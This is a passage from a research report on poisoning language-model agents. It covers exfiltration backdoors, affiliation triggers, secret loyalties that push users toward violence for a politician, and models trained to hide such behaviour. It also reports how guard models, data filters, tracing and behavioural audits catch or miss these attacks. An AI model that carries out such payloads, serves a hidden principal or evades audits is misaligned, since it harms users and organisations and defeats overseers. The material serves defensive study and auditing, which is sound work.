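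The backdoors in the starting models survived clean fine-tuning far better than those planted by Zhan and colleagues, whose success rates fell to 20% or less. Boisvert and colleagues used very high poison rates to create their starting models, which may explain part of the difference. They did not test reinforcement learning, but argue that rewarding an agent only for completing its task would not discourage a leak that doesn't interfere with the task. Zhan and colleagues' results fit this argument, since reinforcement learning barely changed the success rates that remained after fine-tuning.

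### How the defences performed

Boisvert and colleagues first screened the training data with four guard models, which are language models trained to flag harmful text. None caught more than 8% of the directly altered recordings. The one that caught the most also flagged 51.8% of the clean customer-service data, apparently because orders contain addresses and card numbers.

One guard model did much better against planted website instructions, which are visible in the recordings. It caught 69.3% of the poisoned samples and flagged no clean ones. That would still have left about 370 poisoned samples, more than the 225 at which a backdoor first appeared in the web setting.

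Two guard models that checked the agents' inputs and actions during use made little difference. Another method looked for unusual activity along the directions in which fine-tuning had changed the weights. It flagged every attack, but also 97% of harmless customer-service tasks and all harmless web tasks. The team attributes the false alarms to calibration data that did not closely match the agents' real work.

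General-purpose models used as judges had the most uneven results. GPT-5 mini caught every leak in the web tasks with no false alarms, but in customer service it caught none and flagged 89% of harmless cases. The larger GPT-5 caught only 29% of leaks in the web tasks and 23% in customer service. Customer-service agents routinely pass personal data between systems, so a judge has to check each transfer against what the customer asked for to tell whether it is wrong.

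The researchers designed these experiments to meet both conditions for exfiltration. They gave the customer-service agents a tool that could send data to an outside address, and they let the web agents call outside services. Many commercial agents have similar tools, but the success rates do not apply to an agent that lacks them. Boisvert and colleagues point out that even if outgoing connections were blocked, a triggered agent could still delete data, change permissions or send confidential text through an approved email service.

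### Leaking what an agent remembers

Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open models, with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. The models acted as agents that could search the web and look up stored details about a user, such as their name, location and past conversations. The triggers were combinations of one to five ordinary words from livestreaming, dementia care or AI coursework. When a question contained all the words in a combination, the agent retrieved the stored details and sent them out in what looked like a search request. It then answered the question normally.

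In tests with invented user data, the agents did this for 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered questions. The false activation rate on 5,000 general questions was about 1% for one-word triggers and at most 0.3% for longer ones. Scores on a standard conversation benchmark fell by less than 1%.

The false activation rate is low partly because few general questions involve livestreaming or dementia care. Questions from the same field that contained only some of the trigger words would have been a harder test. These triggers are still closer to an affiliation trigger than a random string is, because they select people by occupation or circumstances using words those people would type anyway. An organisation's specialist vocabulary might work in a similar way.

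The agent can also leak more details as a conversation continues. The attacker's server receives the supposed search request, so it can return text that leads the agent to ask the user for missing details. Zhang and Pei estimated this effect from their single-turn results and did not measure it with real users. They estimated that an attacker would obtain about 7.8 of ten personal details in five turns if the user kept cooperating, and about 2.6 if each turn had a 50% chance of continuing the attack.

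They describe the higher figure as an upper bound, and even that may be too generous. Their published formula is

expected details = min(2 × (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵), 10),

where p is the chance that a turn succeeds. The success rates they measured put p between about 0.79 and 0.86 for a cooperative user, which gives between 5.2 and 6.5 details, not 7.8. The conclusion that longer conversations leak more does not depend on the exact number.

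Zhang and Pei also tested two widely used filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard. Both checked the text returned by searches but not the agent's requests, so neither could stop the initial leak.

### From a fixed payload to a secret loyalty

In all of these attacks on agents, the attacker decided in advance what the model should do. A model with a secret loyalty covertly serves a principal and decides more of this for itself.

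*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon et al., 2026) places such models on two axes, which Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises. Activation breadth describes when the model acts, and ranges from waiting for one trigger that the attacker has defined to continually assessing whether the situation offers an opportunity. Action breadth describes what the model does, and ranges from one action specified in advance to whatever it judges most useful to its principal.

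A backdoor that runs a fixed command whenever a company's name appears in a file path is narrow both in what triggers it and in what it can do. The trigger is somewhat broader if the model also responds to the company's products, staff and writing style, including signs that never appeared in the poisoned data. The model can do more if it chooses which files are worth stealing and how to send them. The agents in Boisvert and colleagues' experiments had only a little of this freedom, because the attacker had fixed the form and destination of the transfer and the agents filled in the details.

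At the far end of both axes, the model would need no list of triggers or actions. It might steal a file from one company, give another bad advice, and do nothing at a third because the risk of discovery was too high. The target's identity would be one of many factors in its choice of action. Banerjee and Aarne think the same kind of poisoning could produce either a simple backdoor or a sophisticated loyalty, depending on how capable the model is. In mid-2026, they judged that models could not yet scheme for an attacker in this way but might soon be able to.

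Lamerton and Roger's experiment falls between these extremes. Their models responded to a kind of user rather than a fixed phrase, and wrote encouragement to suit the conversation, but the aim was always the same narrow one.

Behaviour that looks like loyalty can also arise by accident. Kwon and colleagues mention a deployed model that consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The model was Grok 4, which in July 2025 looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the head of its maker, xAI. xAI said the behaviour was unintended.

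### Is a general loyalty much harder to instil?

A fixed backdoor only has to link a trigger to a response, while a general loyalty requires the model to recognise what would help its principal in unfamiliar situations, judge when acting is safe, and keep pursuing the same goal. This suggests that an attacker would need much more data to create a general loyalty. Banerjee and Aarne doubt whether poisoning pretraining data can create one at all, because the change may have to be more precise than such an indirect method allows.

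In the most direct measurement, Lamerton and Roger trained the same seven-billion-parameter model to produce a fixed sentence after a fixed phrase. After 896 training samples, it did so every time. The narrow loyalty reached only about 70% after some 60,000 samples. Lamerton and Roger attribute the difference to the loyalty being a more complex behaviour.

That ratio probably overstates the difficulty of training the loyalty. At around 1,000 samples, the simple backdoor also produced its sentence in 21% of tests without the trigger, and this rate fell to 1% only at 16,000 samples. The loyalty's training data already included counterexamples. The gap in samples needed for each behaviour to become both reliable and selective is closer to a factor of four. The researchers also tested the loyalty on conversations written by a different model from the one that wrote the training conversations,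 which is a harder test than repeating a fixed phrase.

The opposing argument is that the model has already learned most of what it needs. A large model's training data covers the major governments and companies and their aims. It also includes a great deal about propagandists, lobbyists and disloyal employees, so the model can predict fairly well how a covert supporter would behave. A prompt telling it to serve a well-known organisation in secret would give it enough information to begin. On this view, poisoning only has to link a cue to behaviour the model can already produce.

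Research on inductive backdoors supports this to some extent. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on a small set of harmless biographical details that together matched Adolf Hitler, along with a formatting cue. The data never named him, but when the cue was present, the model answered as Hitler, drawing on a large body of knowledge it had before the fine-tuning.

But imitating a famous person when prompted is much easier than pursuing someone's interests over months of varied work. Knowing what a government wants does not make a model tend to help it. Existing knowledge is also less useful when the principal is obscure, such as a small criminal group, because the model would have to learn the group's aims from the poisoned data.

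Lamerton and Roger's models seem to have learned a response to a familiar kind of conversation more than a lasting, general goal of helping the politician. The three main models showed the loyal behaviour in only 40% to 50% of conversations with an automated auditor that knew both the politician and the activating condition. Three versions trained with the poison diluted in ordinary conversations showed it in 0% to 3%, despite rates of 55% to 65% on the standard test.

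A loyalty might also spread to people the attacker didn't intend. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), a post expanding on the position paper, considers an attacker who trains a model to favour one dictator but gets one that favours authoritarian governments in general. The post finds little evidence that this would be a serious obstacle for the attacker, and cites Lamerton and Roger's models as an example of loyalties that did not spread. But those models were trained on counterexamples. A version trained without them also encouraged extreme acts in favour of other politicians in 19% of tests, mostly politicians similar to the intended one.

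If a loyalty can influence any conversation, ordinary training examples may contradict it. According to the post, an attacker who installed such a loyalty partway through training would therefore also have to teach the model to resist later changes.

The evidence so far suggests that it is easy to give a model the relevant knowledge, at least for famous principals, and hard to make it act on that knowledge reliably and selectively, though how hard is unclear. A fairer experiment would train a fixed reaction and an open-ended loyalty to the same standard of reliability and selectivity, for both well-known and obscure principals, and compare how much data each required.

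### What a principal gives defenders to look for

Kwon and colleagues argue that a secret loyalty gives defenders a distinct and workable starting point because it serves a specific principal. Only a limited number of actors have both the means and the motive to subvert a leading model, whereas accidental misalignment could take almost any form. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates that there are about 25 high-priority principals, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, and 500 to 2,000 more if every insider with access to training systems is included.

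The post lists other advantages for defenders. Different companies' models are unlikely to be loyal to the same actor, so defenders can use one model to check another's work. This would fail if an attacker had compromised every company, or if one company's models were far ahead of the rest. Defenders can also try out an attacker's training method themselves and study the traces it leaves. If they find out who installed a loyalty, they can keep that person from trying again, although this would be difficult with a foreign intelligence service.

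Even with a short list of principals, an auditor needs many tests, because they must also guess what activates the loyalty. Testing 25 principals under 40 possible conditions, with 20 trial conversations for each combination, would take 20,000 conversations. Lamerton and Roger expect this kind of search to become too expensive unless auditors can rule out most combinations beforehand.

The advantage is smaller still for a backdoor that exfiltrates one company's files. The backdoor need not encode anything about the attacker except an address, so there may be no favoured actor to find. Defenders would have to search for the target instead, and almost any organisation could be one. But a fixed payload has to send the data to a destination the attacker chose in advance, which gives defenders a clue that a flexible loyalty may not.

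## What filtering the training data can and cannot do

If a developer removes enough poisoned documents before training, the backdoor never forms and nobody has to look for it in the finished model. Developers already filter their data heavily, but mostly for quality.

### Filters that judge quality

Graf and colleagues point out that quality filters were not designed to detect attacks. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested such filters on deliberately error-filled material from a service that opponents of AI run to spoil training data. Website owners can serve this material to AI crawlers in place of their real pages. Three annotators checked a sample of the service's code by hand and found defects, such as broken logic or misused functions, in 66.5% of the files.

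The public filters used for StarCoder2, an open code model, kept 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary files from GitHub. Of the hand-checked files that passed, 65.2% were defective, about the same proportion as before filtering.

The filters for three public web corpora kept 50.8%, 13.0% and 0.1% of the service's prose. Most of the losses came from one formatting rule, which removed genuine technical documentation at an even higher rate. A learned quality classifier placed 42.6% of the service's prose above its threshold, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. The filters responded to form, and errors in the text made no visible difference.

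The team also tested three published poisoning attacks, comparing each set of poisoned examples with clean versions of the same examples. Their survival rates never differed by more than 6.4 percentage points, and in some tests the poisoned versions survived more often.

Output from tools of this kind has already entered a released corpus. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues searched part of FineWeb, a public collection of filtered web text, and found one page of computer-generated nonsense from a trap for AI crawlers. The page has no trigger and is probably harmless, but it suggests that tests on copies of these filters are realistic. The team's copy let through 3.0% of such pages, and the crawl had captured 34 of them, so about one would be expected to get through.

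### Filters that look for poison

Other filters look for poison specifically. The simplest removes every document containing a known string or pattern. It works well when defenders know the pattern, but they rarely do before an attack.

Anomaly scoring flags documents that differ statistically from the rest in their vocabulary, in how well a language model can predict them, or in the activity they cause inside a model. Schuster and colleagues tried two filters of the last kind on poisoned code, but the filters also flagged a large part of the clean code.

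Filtering out hard-to-predict text has a different weakness, because fluent, machine-written documentation is easier to predict than what people write. In Zhang, Jiang and colleagues' tests, such a filter caught a few film reviews that contained a rare trigger word, lowering the share that survived by 3.4 points. But it would have ranked the error-filled documentation above real web pages.

A developer can also have a language model judge each document. The model can respond to meaning, so it may detect a harmful instruction written in ordinary words, but its reliability depends on the task. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six language models the same written criteria for defects that their human annotators had used. The models' agreement with the human verdicts ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The humans' agreement with one another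 was 0.92.

All of these methods are used before training. This section later covers tracing, which looks for the training examples responsible for a behaviour that someone has already seen.

### How much a filter has to catch

Two numbers describe a poison filter. Recall is the share of poisoned documents that it catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are really poisoned. Suppose N poisoned documents reach the filter and K survivors are enough to plant the backdoor. To leave fewer than K, the filter needs

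recall > 1 − K/N.

With K = 250, the number that sufficed in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments, the requirement rises quickly:

| Poisoned documents reaching the filter | Recall needed |
|---|---|
| 500 | Over 50% |
| 2,500 | Over 90% |
| 25,000 | Over 99% |
| 250,000 | Over 99.9% |

A filter's precision, the share of flagged documents that are actually poisoned, depends on how rare the poison is. In a corpus of a billion documents, 2,500 of them poisoned, a filter that catches 90% of the poisoned documents and wrongly flags 0.1% of the clean ones would flag 2,250 poisoned documents and about a million clean ones. Its precision would be about 0.2%. At one minute per document, checking them all would take one person about eight years of full-time work.

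A developer can delete the flagged documents without checking them. A million documents out of a billion is only 0.1% of the corpus, far less than quality filters already remove. Low precision becomes a problem when the wrongly flagged documents are concentrated in one subject, or when the developer wants to know whether an attack took place.

A second filter with the same error rates and independent mistakes would narrow the flagged documents to about 2,025 poisoned and 1,000 clean, few enough for people to read. But if the developer deleted only these, 475 poisoned documents would remain in the corpus. It would be better to delete everything the first filter flags and use the second to choose what people read. In practice, two filters often miss the same documents, so the gain would be smaller.

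*TraceGuard* (2026) describes a purpose-built filter for multimodal data, such as images with captions, that caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples across 19 datasets and at least 90% in each. Three rival filters averaged between 7.4% and 46.9%. TraceGuard also flagged 5.4% of clean examples. At the same rates, filtering the billion documents above would miss only 40 of the 2,500 poisoned ones but remove 54 million clean ones. These rates may not hold for web pages, because poisoned pages give a filter different signals from poisoned captions.

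Low-dose runs by Hu and colleagues suggest that an imperfect filter could greatly weaken some attacks on agents, even if it would fail against the simpler backdoors that Souly and colleagues planted. Hu and colleagues themselves conclude that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough. But when the rare string was the trigger, cutting the poison tenfold, as a filter with 90% recall would, reduced their largest model's final Pass@32 from 20.0% to 0.8%. Each figure comes from a single training run, and the results at the lowest doses were noisy, so they can't support a firm threshold.

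### An experiment in monitoring a dataset

Lamerton and Roger tested a language-model judge on the data they had used to train a model to be secretly loyal to a politician. They mixed the poisoned conversations with ordinary ones at three poison rates and randomly sampled 100 conversations from each mixture. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, rated each conversation from 1 to 5 for how concerning it was as training data. The prompt mentioned neither loyalties nor the politician.

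The table shows how many of the conversations rated 5 were poisoned. The last two columns are estimates that assume each sample contained the expected number of poisoned conversations.

| Poison rate | Rated 5 | Of those, poisoned | Precision | Estimated recall | Clean conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 7 | 5 | 71% | 40% | 2.3% |
| 6.25% | 5 | 3 | 60% | 48% | 2.1% |
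| 3.125% | 3 | 1 | 33% | 32% | 2.1% |

Lamerton and Roger describe this as high precision even at low poison rates, but the counts are too small to establish much. One poisoned conversation out of three is compatible with a true precision from about 6% to 79%. The monitor also seems to have missed between half and two-thirds of the poison. This may be partly because the attack's training data included counterexamples in which the model refuses to help an extremist, and such refusals look like good safety data.

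Precision fell as the poison became rarer, but the monitor did not necessarily get worse. It gave the top rating to two clean conversations in every sample, while there were fewer and fewer poisoned ones to find. If it kept catching 40% of the poisoned conversations and flagging 2% of the clean ones, then at a poison rate of 0.1%, only about 2% of the conversations it flagged would be poisoned.

Lamerton and Roger argue that one flagged conversation is enough to start an investigation. Flagging one is much easier than removing all the poison, and it looks achievable for fine-tuning data. At a poison rate of 0.1%, a developer with this monitor would need to sample about 7,500 conversations for a 95% chance of flagging at least one that is poisoned. The monitor would also flag about 150 clean conversations, which a person could read in a day or so. In the pretraining corpus described above,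 with 2,500 poisoned documents in a billion, the developer would need to sample about three million documents for the same chance, and the monitor would wrongly flag about 60,000 of them.

The poisoned data in this experiment was also fairly blatant, since many of the conversations showed an assistant encouraging political violence. Lamerton and Roger acknowledge that subtler data might evade monitoring entirely.

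### Why an organisation's name is hard to filter

Rules and anomaly scores can find a strange string, but an affiliation trigger may be only a company's name in a file path. Removing every document that mentions the company would keep the model from learning about it. The developer would also have to do this for every organisation that might be a target, because it can't tell from the names which one the attacker chose.

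Hu and colleagues also argue that the plain-prose documents that worked best in their experiments leave little for a filter to detect. They base this on the design of the attack and did not test any filters.

A filter could still look for the payload, or for the payload and the name together. Genuine installation guides contain commands much like the one in Hu and colleagues' attack, so a rule against the command alone would remove a lot of useful documentation. The attacker's fixed address is more distinctive, and an unfamiliar address that appears in thousands of unrelated documents, always near the same company's name, would deserve a closer look. Searching for an address would not work for payloads without a fixed one, such as weakened code or slanted advice.

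Zhang, Jiang and colleagues recommend that developers check whether the functions in a piece of code exist, whether the program works and whether factual claims are true. These checks would catch much of the error-filled material in their study. They would be less effective against a covert attack, because insecure code often runs without problems, and only the company concerned can verify a document's claims about how its internal systems behave.

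### Poison with nothing visible to find

Some data can change a model's behaviour without containing anything a reader would object to. In subliminal learning (Cloud and colleagues, 2025), a model acquires a trait from training data that seems unrelated to that trait. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) used ordinary-looking instruction data to pass a liking for a chosen person, country or religion from one model to another. This also worked between unrelated models, where subliminal learning had mostly failed.

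*Phantom Transfer* tested the same types of filter on its own poisoned data and on more conventional attacks. A word-frequency filter and a language-model judge each caught every poisoned example in a standard backdoor dataset that used an odd trigger word. On the *Phantom Transfer* data, neither flagged more than 6% of examples, about as often as they flagged clean data, even when the judge had a full description of the attack and its target. Having another model paraphrase every answer usually weakened the attack but did not reliably stop it.

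These results show that no inspection of individual documents can be a complete defence, but the attack has limits. In the main experiments every fine-tuning example was poisoned, and in a version with a trigger half of them were. Draganov and colleagues also found that the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, not the number of poisoned examples, whereas Souly and colleagues found the reverse for simple backdoors. An outsider who can add a few hundred documents to a huge corpus could not reach such a share, but a dataset supplier or an employee might. The experiments also covered only opinions and preferences, so it is unknown whether the technique could teach an agent to carry out a specific command.

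### Tracing a behaviour back to its source

Filters fail partly because their designers must decide what counts as suspicious without knowing what the attack does. Tracing avoids this problem by starting from a prompt that produces the bad behaviour. Investigators then estimate how much each training example contributed to that behaviour.

*Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) reports a test on 5,000 fine-tuning examples, 5% of them poisoned. Given a prompt that set off the backdoor, the best method almost perfectly ranked the poisoned examples above the clean ones. Methods based on the usual gradients, which measure how each example changes the weights, did poorly because the clean and poisoned examples were very similar.

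*Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) studies a conditional backdoor, whose trigger works on some prompts but not others. The backdoor succeeded on 80.9% of the prompts where it was meant to activate. After the researchers removed the 10% of training examples that their best method ranked highest, success fell to about 5%, with little change in the model's ordinary accuracy. That method was gradient-based, which seems to conflict with the earlier result, but the difference comes from what the researchers measured. The method scored 0.872 out of 1 for finding the poison when they measured each example's effect on the particular answer, but only 0.481 when they measured its effect on the overall loss. Another method, based on similarity between internal representations, picked out many harmless examples that happened to contain the trigger.

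An affiliation trigger is similarly conditional, since most documents that mention the target company are harmless. Investigators would need to reproduce the full circumstances in which the backdoor activates, such as the real file paths and the kind of request. A company that noticed its agent behaving strangely might have these details in its logs, but the developer would hold the training data, so the two would have to cooperate.

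Tracing can start only after somebody notices an incident, so it cannot prevent the first one. Both experiments also used fine-tuning data. Ranking every document in a pretraining corpus would take far more computation, and removing the poisoned ones would then mean retraining the model.

### Using where the text came from

If a document's content provides little evidence of poisoning, its origin may provide more. Graf and colleagues propose three changes to how developers process web pages.

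Extraction software could separate readers' comments from the main text, and the developer could then delete the comments or filter them more strictly. This would make it harder for a hostile comment to enter the corpus from a page with a good recipe. It would also remove useful discussion, and it would not protect against an attacker who publishes whole pages.

Developers could also sample less often from pages where anyone can post without an account. If they sampled these pages at a tenth of the normal rate, an attacker would need to plant about ten times as many comments to get the same number into training. This seems more practical than deletion, because it keeps some of the legitimate text and does not require anyone to recognise the poison.

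The third proposal is to compare copies of a page from different crawls and treat newly added comments as riskier. Sudden additions across thousands of old pages would stand out. But new comments are normal on a busy page, and the comparison would not flag text that was already in the first copy.

Website owners can also help by restricting who can comment. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages on which Graf and colleagues detected comments, so a stricter default setting, such as requiring an account, could close a large share of comment sections to attackers as sites adopted it.

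Developers could also filter out known sources of poison. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found three sites in the Common Crawl archive that served deliberately bad material. Members of online communities had disclosed all three addresses, and the researchers suggest that developers watch such communities. This should work against activists who publicise their tools, but a spy agency targeting one company would have no reason to announce itself.

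### Records that reveal tampering

Using provenance this way requires records. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers store the address and collection time of every pretraining document, log each change and filter they apply, keep several copies of the data, and regularly check those copies against cryptographic hashes. Forethought proposes tamper-proof tracking of everything that goes into training, so that developers can filter the data before training and search it again during later audits. In January 2026, Forethought suspected that leading AI companies were not yet doing this.

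Such records are most useful against insiders. An employee who slips extra examples into a late stage of training would have to leave a trace in the records or break them. The records offer much less protection against a poisoned web page, which the system would correctly log as a page the crawler collected. Even then, if investigators traced a behaviour to that page, the stored address would help them look for others from the same source.

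*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, warns that a tamper-evident log can show that nobody altered an entry later, but not that the entry was true or complete when someone wrote it. Even someone who knew the exact training data could not be sure how the model would behave, because the training procedure matters too. An inspector cannot simply repeat the training and compare the weights, because most training runs involve some randomness. Proving that particular data produced a particular model would take special secure hardware or cryptography that requires a great deal of computation.

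Keeping filters secret also conflicts with openness. Forethought suggests that companies restrict knowledge of their filters, because an attacker who can repeatedly test poison against a filter may find some that it misses. Graf and colleagues likewise note that open projects publish both their sources and their filtering software. But outsiders can also inspect an open corpus, which is how Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found the planted page in FineWeb. It is uncertain whether secrecy helps with quality filters, since Graf and colleagues gained little by revising their comments using feedback from such a filter. Secrecy may matter more for filters that look for poison, because their details show what the defender knows.

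### What filtering costs the attacker

Even a filter that misses some poison forces an attacker to make more attempts. An additional filter with 90% recall would raise the earlier estimate of 190,000 attempts for 250 planted comments to 1.9 million, and one with 99% recall would raise it to 19 million. Each extra attempt also gives moderators another chance to notice the campaign.

Filters may also push attackers towards weaker forms of poison, although disguising the poison does not weaken every attack. Graf and colleagues' main examples had chat-transcript labels, which a simple rule could remove. Without the labels, the same kind of text shifted the models' preferences almost as much after pretraining. But after clean fine-tuning, the effect nearly disappeared in the two largest models, at 0.1 and −0.3 percentage points, compared with 0.9 and 2.6 for the labelled version. These are small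 differences on a short test, and Hu and colleagues found the opposite, with plain prose producing a much stronger backdoor than transcripts.

Anthropic, which took part in Souly and colleagues' study, considers poisoning "somewhat defense-favored" because the attacker has to commit to the poison before the defender inspects the data and the model. A developer who keeps the corpus can search it again with each new method, while the attacker can't change what the crawler has already collected. The defender's advantage is greatest before training begins. Once the model is in use, a developer who finds the poisoned documents knows what to look for, but the backdoor is still in the weights. If the poison was in the pretraining data, the developer may have to train a new model from scratch.

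## Testing a model by its behaviour

A developer who finds no poison in the training data can still test the finished model, and a company that buys a model often has no other option. A black-box audit uses only the model's inputs and outputs, so almost anyone who can use a model can carry one out without its weights or training data.

### Why ordinary tests miss the attack

Developers test a model on thousands of questions and tasks before release. If none of them contains signs of the target organisation, a well-made backdoor stays inactive and the poisoned model passes.

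Let q be the share of tests that show the trigger, p the share of those tests in which the model produces the payload, and n the number of tests. Each test reveals the payload with probability qp, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

1 − (1 − qp)^n.

Suppose one general test in 10,000 happens to show the right affiliation (q = 0.0001) and the model then produces the payload 8% of the time (p = 0.08). A developer who runs 10,000 general tests will detect the backdoor about 8% of the time. A developer who runs 50 tests that all show the right affiliation (q = 1) will detect it about 98% of the time. Matching that detection rate with general tests would require about 520,000 tests.

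Assuming a payload rate of 8% is cautious for a strong backdoor. The largest agent that Hu and colleagues poisoned had a rate of 50.9%, so five tests with the trigger would usually have been enough to see the payload. But their weakest surviving backdoor had a rate of only 0.07%, so even a tester who knew the trigger would need about 4,300 tests for a 95% chance of seeing the payload.

The formula assumes that the tests are independent, which is not true of one request repeated many times. Payload rates can vary widely between requests, as they did in Hu and colleagues' experiments, so fifty different requests are a better test than one request repeated fifty times.

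The formula also assumes the tester recognises the payload. A log will show a connection to an unknown server, but a tester can easily overlook a slightly weakened line of code. If testers noticed only one payload in ten, the fifty tests above would have a 33% chance of detecting the backdoor, down from 98%.

### Auditing models with a secret loyalty

Lamerton and Roger tested how much an auditor must know in advance. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5 models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights on 60,237 invented conversations. Some demonstrated the loyalty described earlier, in which the model encourages users with extreme views to act for one politician. In the rest, the user lacked such views or favoured a different politician, and the model refused. During training, a penalty kept the models' answers to ordinary questions close to the original models' answers. The researchers also trained one model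 without the refusals and three more on poisoned data diluted with ordinary conversations.

They then audited the models at five levels of knowledge, using five fixed techniques: questioning the model directly, writing the start of its answer, writing the start of its supposedly private reasoning, having it continue plain text outside the chat format, and letting it write both sides of a conversation. Each technique produced 30 replies per model at each level. A reply counted as a detection only if it revealed the specific loyalty, because models often invent hidden objectives when asked leading questions.

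| Level | What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion weights | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | Models can have secret loyalties | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | Also the activating condition, but not the politician | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | Also the politician, but not the condition | 4.7% | 3.3% | 6.0% |
| 5 | Both | 4.7% | 13.3% | 16.7% |

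Each percentage is a share of the 150 replies from all five techniques combined. Thirty replies per technique are too few to rule out a technique that works one time in twenty, but across all seven trained models, none of the 3,150 replies at the first three levels led to detection. When the poison was diluted, the detection rate was at most 0.7% at level 4 and 4.0% at level 5.

The failure at level 3 is surprising, since those auditors knew what activated the loyalty. This may be because most of the techniques rely on the model describing its loyalty. A model can learn to react to a certain kind of conversation without learning to describe the reaction.

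Lamerton and Roger also used Petri, an automated auditor from Anthropic that holds long conversations with a model and scores them. They ran 20 conversations per model at each level. At levels 1 to 4, Petri's scores did not reliably separate the trained models from the untrained ones. At level 5, people who read the transcripts found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of the three main models' conversations.

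The researchers' fixed-phrase backdoor took fewer than 1,000 training samples. Someone who knew the phrase could expose the backdoor in a single test, so the difficulty is finding the phrase. By contrast, even an auditor who knew everything about the loyalty saw the behaviour only about half the time. The study reports no audits of the fixed-phrase model, so it does not establish which of the two is harder to find without such knowledge.

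### When clean models look loyal

The detection formula treats any sighting of the payload as proof, which is reasonable only if clean models never behave that way. At level 5, the untrained model with 1.5 billion weights gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of its conversations with Petri, compared with 40% for the trained version. The loyal behaviour is helping with a harmful request, which small models often do for anyone.

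In an earlier write-up of the project, Lamerton and Roger found that the trained models usually looked more benign than the originals, probably because their training included so many refusals. An auditor who measured only general harmfulness might have judged the poisoned model safer.

A better check is to change only the politician. The researchers did this with four other politicians, using the seven-billion-weight model at level 5. The fixed techniques produced the behaviour in 18% of replies for the real principal and 4% to 8% for the others. Each figure comes from only 50 replies and the margins of error overlap, but three of Petri's four scores also separated the real principal from the rest. At level 4, Petri's scores showed no meaningful difference.

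The study covers one politician and one kind of behaviour, in fairly small models. The loyalty also carried over poorly from the researchers' own test conversations to Petri's. The researchers expect that an attacker with better data could close this gap, which would make the attack more dangerous but also easier for an auditor to expose if they found the right condition.

Behavioural tests are less likely to mistake a clean model for a poisoned one when the payload is an unusual action. Hu and colleagues' clean agents never ran the attacker's command, even on requests containing the trigger, so a single occurrence would have been strong evidence of poisoning.

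### Searching for an unknown trigger

If the trigger is one short word, a tester can search for it by trying many words. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built about 800 backdoored models and searched some of them this way. They added each of about 24,000 candidate words or word pieces to about 150 prompts, for a total of about 3.6 million prompts per model, and ranked the candidates by how often the payload followed. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17.

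The search was considerably easier because the researchers knew the payload, included the real trigger among the candidates, and put each candidate where the trigger had been in training. Even so, many harmless words also set off the payload. In one Llama model trained to drop its refusals, the typical random candidate worked 53% of the time, and in a Qwen model the real trigger ranked 345th. The method also becomes impractical for longer triggers, since 24,000 words make 576 million ordered pairs.

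In an accompanying post, Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants it to do. A search for any conditional behaviour would also find countless harmless ones, such as answering in Spanish when asked to. A good backdoor also doesn't change the model's behaviour until its trigger appears. The argument is persuasive when both trigger and payload are unknown. But a company worried about an attack on itself already knows roughly what the trigger would be, so it can look for any unexplained change in behaviour when its name appears.

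Testers can sometimes get a model to reveal its trigger. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes a test set of 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, all trained not to confess. One behaviour depends on the user's affiliation, with the model giving only positive feedback to users who are researchers at Anthropic. An automated investigator that could only chat with the models rarely discovered this behaviour.

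The investigator did much better with a tool that set up many varied conversations and had the model write the user's next message. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different AI companies and identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another.

Letting the model write the user's messages had revealed nothing at Lamerton and Roger's first three levels. They started from ten handwritten prompts about hidden objectives or loyalties, whereas the tool that Sheshadri and colleagues used generated up to 100 varied conversations at a time and let the investigator follow up on what it saw. That difference may explain why Sheshadri and colleagues got a better result. However, on the models with the most effective training against confession by demonstration, no tool raised the investigator's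 success rate by more than 2.1 percentage points. In some models, examples of the hidden behaviour also made up half of the fine-tuning conversations, so the users these models invent may be more revealing than those invented by a model poisoned by a few web pages. Many commercial services also do not let customers make the model write the user's turn.

### Testing a model under the organisation's own name

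A developer can list organisations to test, starting with likely targets such as ministries, defence contractors and large banks, although nobody can list every string an attacker might choose. A company has an easier task because it needs to test only its own name.

The company also knows signs that outsiders would have to guess, such as its internal project names, directory layout and document templates. It can run the agent on an isolated copy of its working environment, with invented secrets in place of real ones. The agent then encounters most of the signs an attacker could have used, and the company does not have to work out which one matters.

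To tell whether the affiliation causes a behaviour, testers can use matched pairs: two versions of the same task that differ only in whom the model appears to be working for. CrowdStrike's comparison of code written for different groups was a test of roughly this kind. For an agent, testers would have to change the name consistently in file paths, email addresses, copyright notices and standing instructions. Several versions of each task are useful:

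- one with the organisation's real name and identifiers;
- one with a similar organisation, to show whether the model is reacting to the whole industry;
- one with an invented organisation, to show whether it is reacting to the presence of any name;
- one with no organisation, to show how it behaves by default.

A tester who uses only a similar organisation as a control can miss a backdoor, because related names can trigger it too. Hughes and colleagues trained a model to react to phrases referring to one US president, and the names of two other presidents then set off the payload up to 97% of the time. A tester who compared only presidents might have seen no difference and concluded that the model was clean.

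Testers should run every version several times, in random order and with the same settings, since a model's output varies by chance. The person or language model scoring the results should not see the organisation's name, which could influence the score.

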